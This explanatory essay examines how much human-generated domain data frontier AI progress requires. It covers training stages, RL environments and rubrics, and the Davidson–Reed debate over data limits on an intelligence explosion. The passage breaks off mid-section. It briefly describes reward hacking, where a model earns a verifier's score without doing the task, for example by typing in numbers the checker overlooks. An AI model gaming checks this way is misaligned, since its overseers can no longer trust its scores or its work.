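# How much human-generated domain data frontier AI progress still requires

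## What human data goes into a frontier model

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, learn nearly everything they can do from data, much of which began as human work. Some of it is text that people wrote for one another. A growing part consists of worked examples, marking schemes and practice tasks that AI companies commission from lawyers, bankers and programmers. Domain data shows how people do the work of a particular field. It is not yet known how much more of it AI progress requires. Because such data is slow to collect for most occupations, an AI that needed little of it could spread through the economy much faster than one that needed a great deal.

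Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, thinks data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he expects AI to take over AI research first. An intelligence explosion would follow, in which these systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate. The explosion would produce learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does, and companies could then gather the data for other jobs within months. He defended the same conclusion that November in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

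Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, disagrees. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most tasks the data an AI would practise on does not exist. Companies will generate it only by using AI across the economy and seeing where it fails. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), writing that companies need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field" they want a model to master. Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by his earlier point that today's models lack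 basic learning abilities, but he has revised his estimates of how soon AI will do AI research and how much progress that will produce in a year.

### One skill through the stages of training

Junior bankers routinely build financial models. The banker takes a company's accounts, writes down assumptions about growth, costs and borrowing, and links them by formulas in a spreadsheet workbook to forecasts of profit and cash and an estimate of what the company is worth. Changing an assumption should update every figure that depends on it.

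An AI is first exposed to this skill in pretraining, where it learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical work on generative models, attributes most of a model's general abilities to this stage. The text on finance includes textbooks, company filings, news of takeovers and forum threads about broken formulas. People supplied all of it, almost none of them with AI in mind. Machines can filter out the poor parts and rewrite the good ones. But the text mostly lacks any record of the work in progress. Reed complains that for most tasks the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no trace of the steps. Davidson does not dispute this, and one of his own examples of a possible shortage is a company whose data contains finished financial models but never the process of building one.

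Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes one for programming that uses code repositories, commit histories, build logs and a small share of records of AI agents at work. Commit histories are useful because they preserve the order in which programmers made changes. Few other trades keep such a record. Reed points out that closing a funding round, for example, has no equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers store their code and its history.

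Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate expert trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a skilled person doing a task. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a paper on two AI research agents, represents a trajectory as a series of triplets, each consisting of a thought, an action and an observation. In a spreadsheet task, the thought might be that interest should depend on the average debt over the year. The action is typing a formula into a cell, and the observation is the resulting figure or error message.

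A person can write a trajectory, or demonstration, by doing the job and explaining it along the way. OpenAI has hired more than 100 former investment bankers to do this in a project code-named Mercury. According to El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, they write prompts and build financial models; The Decoder adds that each participant builds one a week and refines it after feedback. A strong AI model can write trajectories too. The MiroThinker team used model-written trajectories and used rules to remove repetition and malformed commands from them. *Priming Base Models* calls the data for this stage mostly synthetic, meaning that a model produced it. But a model can only write good trajectories for work that some model can already do. *Controllable AI* argues that imitation mostly draws out and formats ability that the model already has.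 If so, a model that learned little about workbooks in pretraining may gain less from demonstrations, whoever writes them, than their number suggests.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The verifier may be a program, a proof checker or another AI model. The attempts take place in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or program with tasks and a verifier. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in this trade for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of an Excel clone. The task might be to summarise revenue by region from raw figures, and the verifier compares the result with a reference solution. The same clone can be used for hundreds of tasks.

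Environments differ a good deal in how much people must contribute. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) began with a public Excel help forum, where users had posted workbooks with problems and others had replied with suggestions. Coding agents read each thread and built a reference workbook, and rules threw out any that produced errors. During training, a program checks whether the cells that matter in the model's workbook match the reference. No paid expert took part, though the forum's users had done a lot of the thinking. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model writes the tasks, the database behind them, the tools and the checking code, so not even forum users are needed. The result may not resemble a real office, however. One researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has AI write buggy copies of websites, and that this has produced a large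 number of useless environments.

Matching cells works when the right answer is in a known place. A workbook built from scratch has many acceptable layouts, and it can contain all the right numbers and still be useless to a colleague. Grading it takes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, for work that no program can check. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) wrote 129 criteria for financial workbooks in *MBABench-2.0*. One requires that formulas contain no typed-in numbers. Another requires a single labelled date that sets the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a deal by changing one cell. Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, including whether the final figures are right. A grading model checks the other 109, which need judgement, such as whether the row labels are clear.

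Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, document the division of labour more fully than commercial suppliers do. Their 100 banking tasks exist to test models, and they ask developers not to train on them, but the parts are those of a training environment. For each task a banker wrote the request as a senior colleague would phrase it, added any files it needed, did the job, explained the steps and the judgement calls, and wrote the rubric. At least three other bankers then reviewed the result. Language models drafted criteria for the bankers to adapt, flagged redundant ones, and grade the finished work. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w_i*, from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical", and *p_i* is 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails:

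score = 100 × Σ *w_i p_i* / Σ *w_i*

A model can also write the whole checklist, as in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), where it derives yes/no items from the wording of the task. The quality of such a checklist depends on how well the model understands the job, so it may omit a convention that every banker takes for granted but the request doesn't mention.

### How a verifier produces training data

Patel's June essay describes RL as a way of generating synthetic data, in which a company uses computation to generate attempts at a task until a verifier accepts some, then trains the model on those. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, but a person or model still has to pose it and define success in a form that a machine can apply.

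The arithmetic shows where this breaks down. Suppose the model makes *G* attempts at one task and attempt *i* earns the reward *r_i*. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage of attempt *i* = *r_i* − (*r_1* + … + *r_G*) / *G*

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier only passes or fails attempts, and a fraction *p* of them pass, a pass has an advantage of 1 − *p* and a failure has −*p*. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) concludes that the effective dataset is smaller than the number of tasks, because the model learns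 mainly from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

So the model must already succeed sometimes. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. At 0.1%, it is about 6%, and most of the computation is wasted. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model's initial pass rate may be far lower when the task is to build a workbook with hundreds of linked formulas, which takes a banker a full day.

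Expert trajectories are one way to raise a model's reward above zero, which is the main reason Patel gave for needing so many. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide, likewise recommends getting imitation working first, then turning to partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Partial credit means breaking a task into many checks, so that a half-finished attempt scores higher than an empty one. *T1* (2026) does this for long tasks in a computer terminal, and a rubric can do it for a workbook. Chi and colleagues, who had no demonstrations to start from, raised their model's chances of success before training began by giving it purpose-built spreadsheet tools and a routine of inspecting, editing and checking.

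Barber and Denain report that AI companies reuse a model's successful attempts as examples for imitation. The model then supplies trajectories that an expert would otherwise have to write, while people still supply the tasks and the standards for judging attempts. Mistakes in those standards also get into the data. Reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task, was a top concern among the interviewees. For example, a verifier that overlooks typed-in numbers will train a model to type them in.

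### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage, a division he credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. Quantity is how much data a company has of a kind it already holds. A company that has trained on all of Wikipedia and would gain from another Wikipedia is short of quantity. Quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill it already covers. A collection of student workbooks is short of quality if the aim is a workbook that a bank could send to a client. Coverage is whether the training data contains a skill at all. A company that has thousands of finished workbooks but no record of anyone building one is short of coverage.

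A model can generate more examples of the kinds of work it has already seen, and with a good verifier it can pick out the best of its own attempts. Covering new kinds of work is harder, because a model will struggle to invent realistic examples of work it has never seen. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Reed is about this coverage.

The amount of human data needed also depends on the learner's sample efficiency and transfer. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel estimates that a person takes in around 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of language by adulthood, while a frontier model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions, which is fifty thousand to a million or more times as many. Transfer is improvement in one field that results from training in another. For example, a junior banker who used to write software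 will pick up spreadsheet formulas quickly because of transfer. Her sample efficiency then determines how many workbooks she must build before her manager stops correcting them.

Davidson suspects that the two weaknesses are intertwined in today's AI, and he uses one term for both because either makes a model poor at whatever it has little data on. They differ when there is no data at all. If a skill takes *N* examples to learn, a learner *k* times as efficient needs *N*/*k*, but a company with no examples still has none, however large *k* is. Reed presses this point, and Davidson replies, roughly, that a small enough *N* is quick to collect. Davidson also distinguishes transferring a trained network from transferring the method that trained it. For example, a network that has learned chess cannot play Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games.

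### Three phases in which data could run short

Davidson divides future AI progress into phases, each with a different data shortage. In the first, AI companies are still trying to automate AI research. Code is abundant, but little data shows research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through RL transfer poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Davidson thinks a significant delay in this phase is plausible.

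The second phase is the acceleration that may follow, when AI does the research. Today's models learned current techniques from millions of human-written posts and code examples, but the AI's discoveries would not come with such material. Training data would also have to become better than anything the best humans produce. He expects both problems to slow the intelligence explosion but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

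An AI trained to do AI research would still lack data on how most other jobs work. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed thinks the data would come only through deployment, and so only as fast as AI is deployed.

Both men expect data to cause some delay, but they differ on how long. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Reed's view that even if every worker at a chipmaker wore a camera, the first months of recordings would probably not work, and that such frictions would add several years to the process. The article gives the sceptics' range as maybe five years, maybe twenty, maybe longer. None of these figures comes from a calculation. Davidson offers his one-year figure as a guess, and Reed says much the same of his claim that AI companies lack the right data.

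## Arguments about whether automated AI research needs more human data

In his Forethought essay, Davidson concedes more about the automation of AI research than about anything after it. He says the length of the delay depends on how well RL skills transfer as companies scale up RL and, if they transfer badly, on how hard it is to gather data on researchers' particular tasks. He leaves both questions open and says he has not focused on this phase.

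Reed expects skills to transfer badly. He told Transformer that AI research consists of a great many skills that each take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research agendas, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips inside them. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. The start-up Mechanize describes each RL environment as about a week's work for one engineer, who builds it to correct one observed failure in a frontier model. In his own essay, Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by adding skills this way, as companies do today. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI companies, also told Transformer that experts are the limiting factor. His firm trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and the supply of top specialists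 in such attacks is limited.

Some of the skills on Reed's list don't matter for this phase. An intelligence explosion driven by software uses a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the AI doesn't need to know how to make them. Most of the other skills belong to people who already work at AI companies. An AI company can watch its researchers at work, ask them why they did something, and try a new model on the real job straight away, which it can't do with surgeons. Partly for this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Such a rise in five months would be surprising if every skill needed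 its own long data collection, though the work automated first may be the work with the best data.

Data looks scarcest for research taste. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that experienced researchers would be right about 77% of the time. Frontier models ranged from about 41%, no better than guessing, to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Yet Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. The difference may be that finished experiments leave a record of whether the idea worked, while researchers' opinions of untried proposals usually go unrecorded. If so, automated research would produce much of the missing data, but only if the experiments were run.

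Research could also speed up before AI masters every skill. Davidson dates the start of an intelligence explosion to the point when a company would progress about as fast with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Humans would still do the work for which there is little data, because AI would be weakest there. He roughly estimates that the company would by then have ten times as much research labour, with software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

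### Data better than any expert could supply

Davidson expects data quality to become harder to improve once the explosion has begun. Today companies improve it mostly by drawing on existing skill, through experts' demonstrations or complex software that a model has to recreate. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a company can easily derive from experts or their work. Above that ceiling, the AI must construct better data itself. It might think for a long time about one demonstration, so that its successor learns to do the same task quickly. This takes computation that the company could have used for experiments, and in a software-driven explosion the supply of computation barely grows.

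The ceiling matters because forecasts of an explosion extrapolate the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of that fall may be due to better data. If so, companies achieved part of the past rate by using up existing human skill. Davidson accepts that these forecasts, including his own, would be too aggressive if data became much harder to improve.

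He doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An expert can set a task she couldn't do herself, as long as she can verify the result, and the successful attempts are then better than anything a person could demonstrate. In AI research, results can often be checked by experiment, for example by testing whether a new training method reaches the same performance with less computation. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and keep those that help, while advances in biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback.

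But only some AI research has a test this clear. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model elsewhere. Reed gives an example of a check that measures too little. On a well-known programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders accept. A company that trained on such grades would get data above the human ceiling only in the respects that the grader measures.

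Davidson gives a reason to think the effect is small. In many areas, data has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and progress there may not have slowed. A footnote to the Forethought essay describes a version in which the effect reverses. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past trends already include that drag. Once AI passes the ceiling, the drag would disappear and progress would be faster than forecast. Davidson leans towards a sudden slowdown instead, because constructing data is a different activity from extracting it. The reversed version also assumes that the difficulty stops rising at the ceiling, which nobody has shown.

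### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson's other source of delay is the lack of human writing about the techniques that AI will invent. Today's language models understand the Transformer, the neural network design that nearly all of them use, because people have written so much about it. An AI that matches human researchers will probably still learn far less efficiently than they do, so much of its ability will come from such material.

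When an AI invents a technique, its successors must learn to use and improve it without human data on it. If the AI also invents better programming languages and new ways to organise research, existing code and RL environments become less useful. An AI could therefore match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but do worse than them on techniques it has just created.

The company could write up its discoveries, but a few papers would not be enough for a model that needed millions of examples to learn earlier techniques. It would have to generate a similarly large and varied collection of explanations, exercises and code, and synthetic data often teaches models less than human data does. Alternatively, it could make training more sample-efficient, or improve the model's ability to learn from material it reads while working. Davidson calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". A company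 can avoid it by keeping to familiar techniques, but forgoing better ones also slows progress.

Human researchers face a milder version of the problem, since nobody has much experience with a new technique. Davidson expects AI to eventually overtake them at learning new techniques, because it could read everything about each one and practise it across thousands of copies at once.

Davidson's essay gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. In the summary, every new paradigm arrives without a literature and requires about the same extra effort. In the main text, the tax disappears once AI can master a concept from little data. A reader commenting on the newsletter version argues that research taste has to keep up as the field moves, so an AI needs to renew it from few examples. The commenter sees a good chance that an accelerating explosion is difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly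 human sample efficiency, whereas Davidson expects that efficiency to be one of the explosion's results. The essay *You can't skip exploration* adds that even the best reasoner in the world, with everyone's general knowledge, would still have to run experiments to make new discoveries. Davidson relies on the AI's numbers and speed to make up for its poor learning until better methods arrive, but no measurement yet shows whether they would.

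### Whether a handicap can stop acceleration

Davidson judges that the two problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion, but he doesn't derive this estimate. His more important claim is that a constant handicap delays an accelerating process without ending the acceleration. In his example, two steps that would have taken four months and one month instead take six months and one and a half months. The table applies the same reasoning to three steps, with times in months.

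| Step | No data shortage | Handicap of 1.5 at every step | Handicap of 2, then 4, then 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Total | 21 | 31.5 | 72 |

Steps keep getting shorter only if the handicap grows more slowly than the underlying steps shrink. If the handicap is constant, each step still takes half as long as the one before, but if it doubles each time, every step takes 24 months.

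The arithmetic is correct, and the dispute is over whether the handicap stays constant. Davidson argues that it does, because once AI is past the ceiling, no later step can draw on human data, so the lack of it hinders each step equally. But even if the AI loses the same help at each step, replacing that help could become easier or harder.

Further improvements could become harder to achieve for several reasons. Each gain in the quality of demonstrations may take more computation than the last. Researchers may use up the improvements that a quick test can reveal, leaving those that appear only in a full training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Human experts can help to build data early in an intelligence explosion, but Davidson expects them to become obsolete fairly deep into it. Lambert had already observed in *State of play of AI progress*, published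 on Interconnects, that "every subsequent task is getting more expensive to solve". However, better sample efficiency would reduce the data that each new technique requires, and a growing AI workforce could produce more data.

Lambert expects the frictions to win. In the "lossy self-improvement" of his title, AI becomes central to AI development, but more agents bring more repetition and waste, and progress looks closer to linear than exponential. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about the limits of working in parallel. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, then:

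speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Under Amdahl's law, if 90% of a job can be divided among agents, even ten thousand of them make the whole job less than ten times as fast. Lambert's case rests partly on human supervision, which Anthropic's figures suggest AI companies are already reducing. But the law would still apply to AI agents that have to wait for the result of one experiment before choosing the next.

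Numbers from Chan and colleagues show how quickly a handicap would have to grow. Their quantity *r*, the returns to research effort, compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

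That calculation leaves out shortages of data and computation. A constant 50% handicap would stretch the 17 months to about 26. But a handicap that grew by 31% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration, because 0.76 × 1.31 is about 1. That is much less growth than in the table, where the handicap had to double at every step. Two of the three estimates also have uncertainty ranges that extend below 1, where progress would fade even with unlimited data. Davidson co-wrote the review with others, including senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the review isn't an independent check on his essay.

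### A model of the feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their model has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, doubles when the training computation needed for a given capability halves. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* stands for AI capabilities. An elasticity, written ε(output, input), is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself when:

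ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term measures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.3, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 1%. The sum is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If a 1% gain in capabilities instead sped up discovery by 1.6%, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

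In the model, data is an input to capabilities, alongside algorithms and training computation. A data shortage can change the elasticities but not the condition itself. If the shortage cuts capabilities by the same percentage at every level, the elasticities don't change, which is the mathematical form of Davidson's constant handicap. If the shortage becomes more severe as algorithms improve, each gain in efficiency adds less capability, and the sum can drop below 1.

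To test the condition roughly against real figures, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate at about 6.5. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The third is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, which must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

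The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

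The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, so the true value is very likely further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same calculation that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

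### Spending on data as an input

The calibration includes human researchers and the computation for running experiments and AI researchers, but not spending on data. Herbie Bradley argues that models of an intelligence explosion should treat such spending as an input. In a remark that Reed quotes, he also objects to picturing an AI lab as a black box that can improve "with no outside dependencies". If past progress depended on buying more and more data from outside experts, extrapolating that progress means assuming that the purchases will keep growing.

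The omission could change the result noticeably. Suppose data had made up a fifth of research spending and had grown tenfold a year while the other inputs tripled. Total inputs would then have grown faster than algorithmic efficiency, so the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.82 and the threshold would rise from 15% to about 19%. These figures are only illustrative, because Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue thinks that spending is heading for more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

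David Rein, another AI researcher, replies to Bradley that existing data would be enough to find better algorithms. Davidson's reasoning about data quantity supports this reply. Software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment, for example to compare two training methods.

Rein's reply works well for the search for better learning methods. It works less well for gains that consist of new data, such as an RL environment for a skill that models lack, because researchers can't use an old dataset to teach or test that skill. AI may take over some of the work of creating such data, though. Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data might be easier to automate and expand than the filtering of pretraining text, which looks to them like a one-time gain. In a longer version of their model, AI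 companies can also pay for data with revenue from better AI. This adds another feedback loop, which they expect to be slower than the one through algorithms.

Davidson sees a greater obstacle to the explosion in algorithmic advances that pay off only when companies train with more computation and data. If progress would be half as fast with training computation held constant, *r* would also halve. The average estimate in Chan and colleagues' review would drop from about 1.4 to 0.7, and the explosion would fade. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computation because a fixed supply of chips causes it, whatever data is available.

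### Acceleration that stays narrow

Reed's point about the many skills in AI research has a counterpart in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Suppose training depends on two processes with efficiencies *A₁* and *A₂*, whose costs add up, and AI can improve only the second:

1/*A* = 1/*A₁* + 1/*A₂*

If both start at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. Improving *A₂* a hundredfold raises it to 0.99, and improving *A₂* further can't raise it above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI research would speed up for a while, but further speedup would then depend on progress in the part that AI can't yet do, perhaps because it lacks the data to learn it.

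Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so that research can accelerate while the rest of the economy changes little. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them, and the paper suggests that a lack of data on other kinds of work could limit this. In the near term, Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one, with the fastest progress in software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. But an AI optimising only benchmarks might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets models keep learning while in use, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

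## Arguments about whether AI can learn other occupations without large new datasets

Suppose AI companies have automated their own research and progress has accelerated. Their systems are superb at designing and training AI models but have never settled an insurance claim or run a hospital ward. Reed named his essay after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its own tests without getting much better at other jobs. Davidson, however, guesses that the same AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

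Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* offers a third view, that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs with little left to learn. Research jobs also require acting independently, handling images and other media, and staying coherent over long projects. But Davidson's explosion begins before AI can do the whole job, while humans still do the parts of research that it does badly, so the AI might still have large gaps in its abilities afterward.

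### Practice, and the records that nobody kept

Reed assumes that AI, like people, can't get good at most things without practice. He points out that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be nowhere near able to practise law. He thinks this unevenness comes mainly from what the training data covers, and he sees no reason it would end once AI took over AI research.

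Davidson accepts most of this. In the Forethought essay, he expects the network that emerges from an intelligence explosion to learn a job as a law graduate does, rather than be able to do any job immediately. The premise leaves open how much practice an AI would need and how much practice at one job helps with another. Training experiments can measure both.

Reed also argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. For example, he says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well, because it learned to produce advice that looks good rather than moves that win. He compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He considers programming the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself. He also makes an exception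 for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can try out its models on its own business.

He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position today.

However, data that AI companies don't have may still exist. Offices keep emails, drafts, case files and recorded calls. Reed's own policy advice depends on this, since he urges the owners of such data to use their bargaining power and says that Europe has a rich stockpile from its science and industry. For much office work, the shortage is partly due to AI companies' lack of access to existing data. Less data exists for work that people do with their hands or settle face to face.

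Reed's third point is the one about zero examples, which no gain in sample efficiency can overcome. Davidson's reply depends on a learner so efficient that companies could collect the data it needs in months. He sees four routes to such a learner:

- better algorithms for training from scratch
- better learning from material that the AI reads while working
- synthetic data built up from a small amount of real data
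- an entirely new approach, found by searching many at once

He is unsure about the first because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. He thinks the second is likely to work if AI can reason in "neuralese" (internal representations instead of words), which would let it form new concepts on the job. He expects some combination of the four to match or beat human efficiency.

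### Whether a learning method carries over to new fields

All four routes would be developed on digital tasks, many of them simulated, so the result might be good only at digital tasks. Davidson responds that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly, and this distinction is central to his case.

The millions of numbers in a chess network are useless for Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure works for both games. The program plays against itself and adjusts towards the moves that led to wins. Likewise, a Transformer trained on text can't label images, but the Transformer design, which researchers developed for language, also works for images, audio and robot control. Davidson's third example is the human brain. Evolution shaped it for hunting on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory. A physicist can't practise medicine, but she could have become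 a doctor using the same ability to learn.

Davidson adds that AI companies have an advantage over evolution because they can aim for transfer and measure it, whereas evolution never selected the brain for usefulness at other tasks. Companies could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and complicated government IT systems, along with a few real jobs. They would repeat this until they found a method that transferred.

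His examples support only part of this conclusion. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so it could play millions of practice games with undisputed results. The Transformer also worked on images, but each new network still had to learn from a large collection of them. Both methods worked in new fields that supplied either plentiful data or a perfect simulator, and Reed says most occupations have neither. Of his examples, only the brain learns from little data in fields that had no part in shaping it. This ability is less striking than it seems, because people created modern occupations for human learners and wouldn't have kept any that humans couldn't learn.

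Research on automatically discovering learning algorithms offers a small test of these arguments. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a neural network learn the rule by which game-playing agents learn. The rule takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for updating the agent's network. Training then adjusts the rule so that agents earn more reward. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a rule discovered on Atari games beat earlier hand-designed rules on those games and also worked on unfamiliar games such as NetHack, which supports Davidson's argument. But a rule discovered on a more varied set of games performed even better, which supports Reed's view that a good learning algorithm needs a diverse set of problems.

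People had designed all those games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether a learning rule could be trained on random games instead. Gaspard generated games from random neural networks, kept sixteen in which learning helped, and trained the rule on those alone. New agents then used the rule to learn six human-designed games. In each of the six, they averaged a higher score than agents using the untrained rule, but a lower score than agents using DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm.

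The rule did much better on random games, closing 96% of the gap between random play and DQN even on four games it had not trained on. Its results on human-designed games were erratic. In Space Invaders, three agents scored close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34. The rule therefore learned something from artificial problems that carried over to human-designed games, though not enough to compete. The random games may have been too alike, or the training too short. Gaspard trained the rule once, for about 225 million steps, while the best Atari-only rule from Oh and colleagues took roughly 34 billion.

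*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, introduces a general algorithm called Dreamer, partly because retuning an RL algorithm for a sufficiently new kind of task, such as when moving from video games to robotics, takes substantial effort, expertise and computation. So learning algorithms haven't always transferred as smoothly as Davidson's examples suggest, although a large AI workforce could do much of the retuning.

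Reed doubts that researchers looking for a way for AI to learn on the job could recognise the right algorithm from inside a data centre. If they had no real problems to test on, he doesn't think they could tell which of two methods was better.

Davidson's testing procedure addresses much of the concern about needing large new datasets, because comparing two algorithms takes only a sample of real work. For example, a company could give both algorithms the same few hundred hours of recordings from each of 30 occupations and have experts judge the results. This would take far less data than teaching an AI every job.

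But a long search would also introduce errors. Suppose a company tests 1,000 equally good algorithms, and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The winner will look about 6.5 points better than it is. Retesting it on new tasks would reveal this error, but more digital tests won't reveal a weakness that all digital tests miss, such as an inability to learn when results take months to arrive. Reed's question therefore shows that researchers would need some real work and people who can judge it, but not access to the whole economy.

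### Judging success in a simulation

Reed also doubts that simulations can replace missing data, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether it is getting better at it. In a footnote, he takes up the writer Scott Alexander's idea that the only informative test of whether an AI can run a restaurant is to have it open one.

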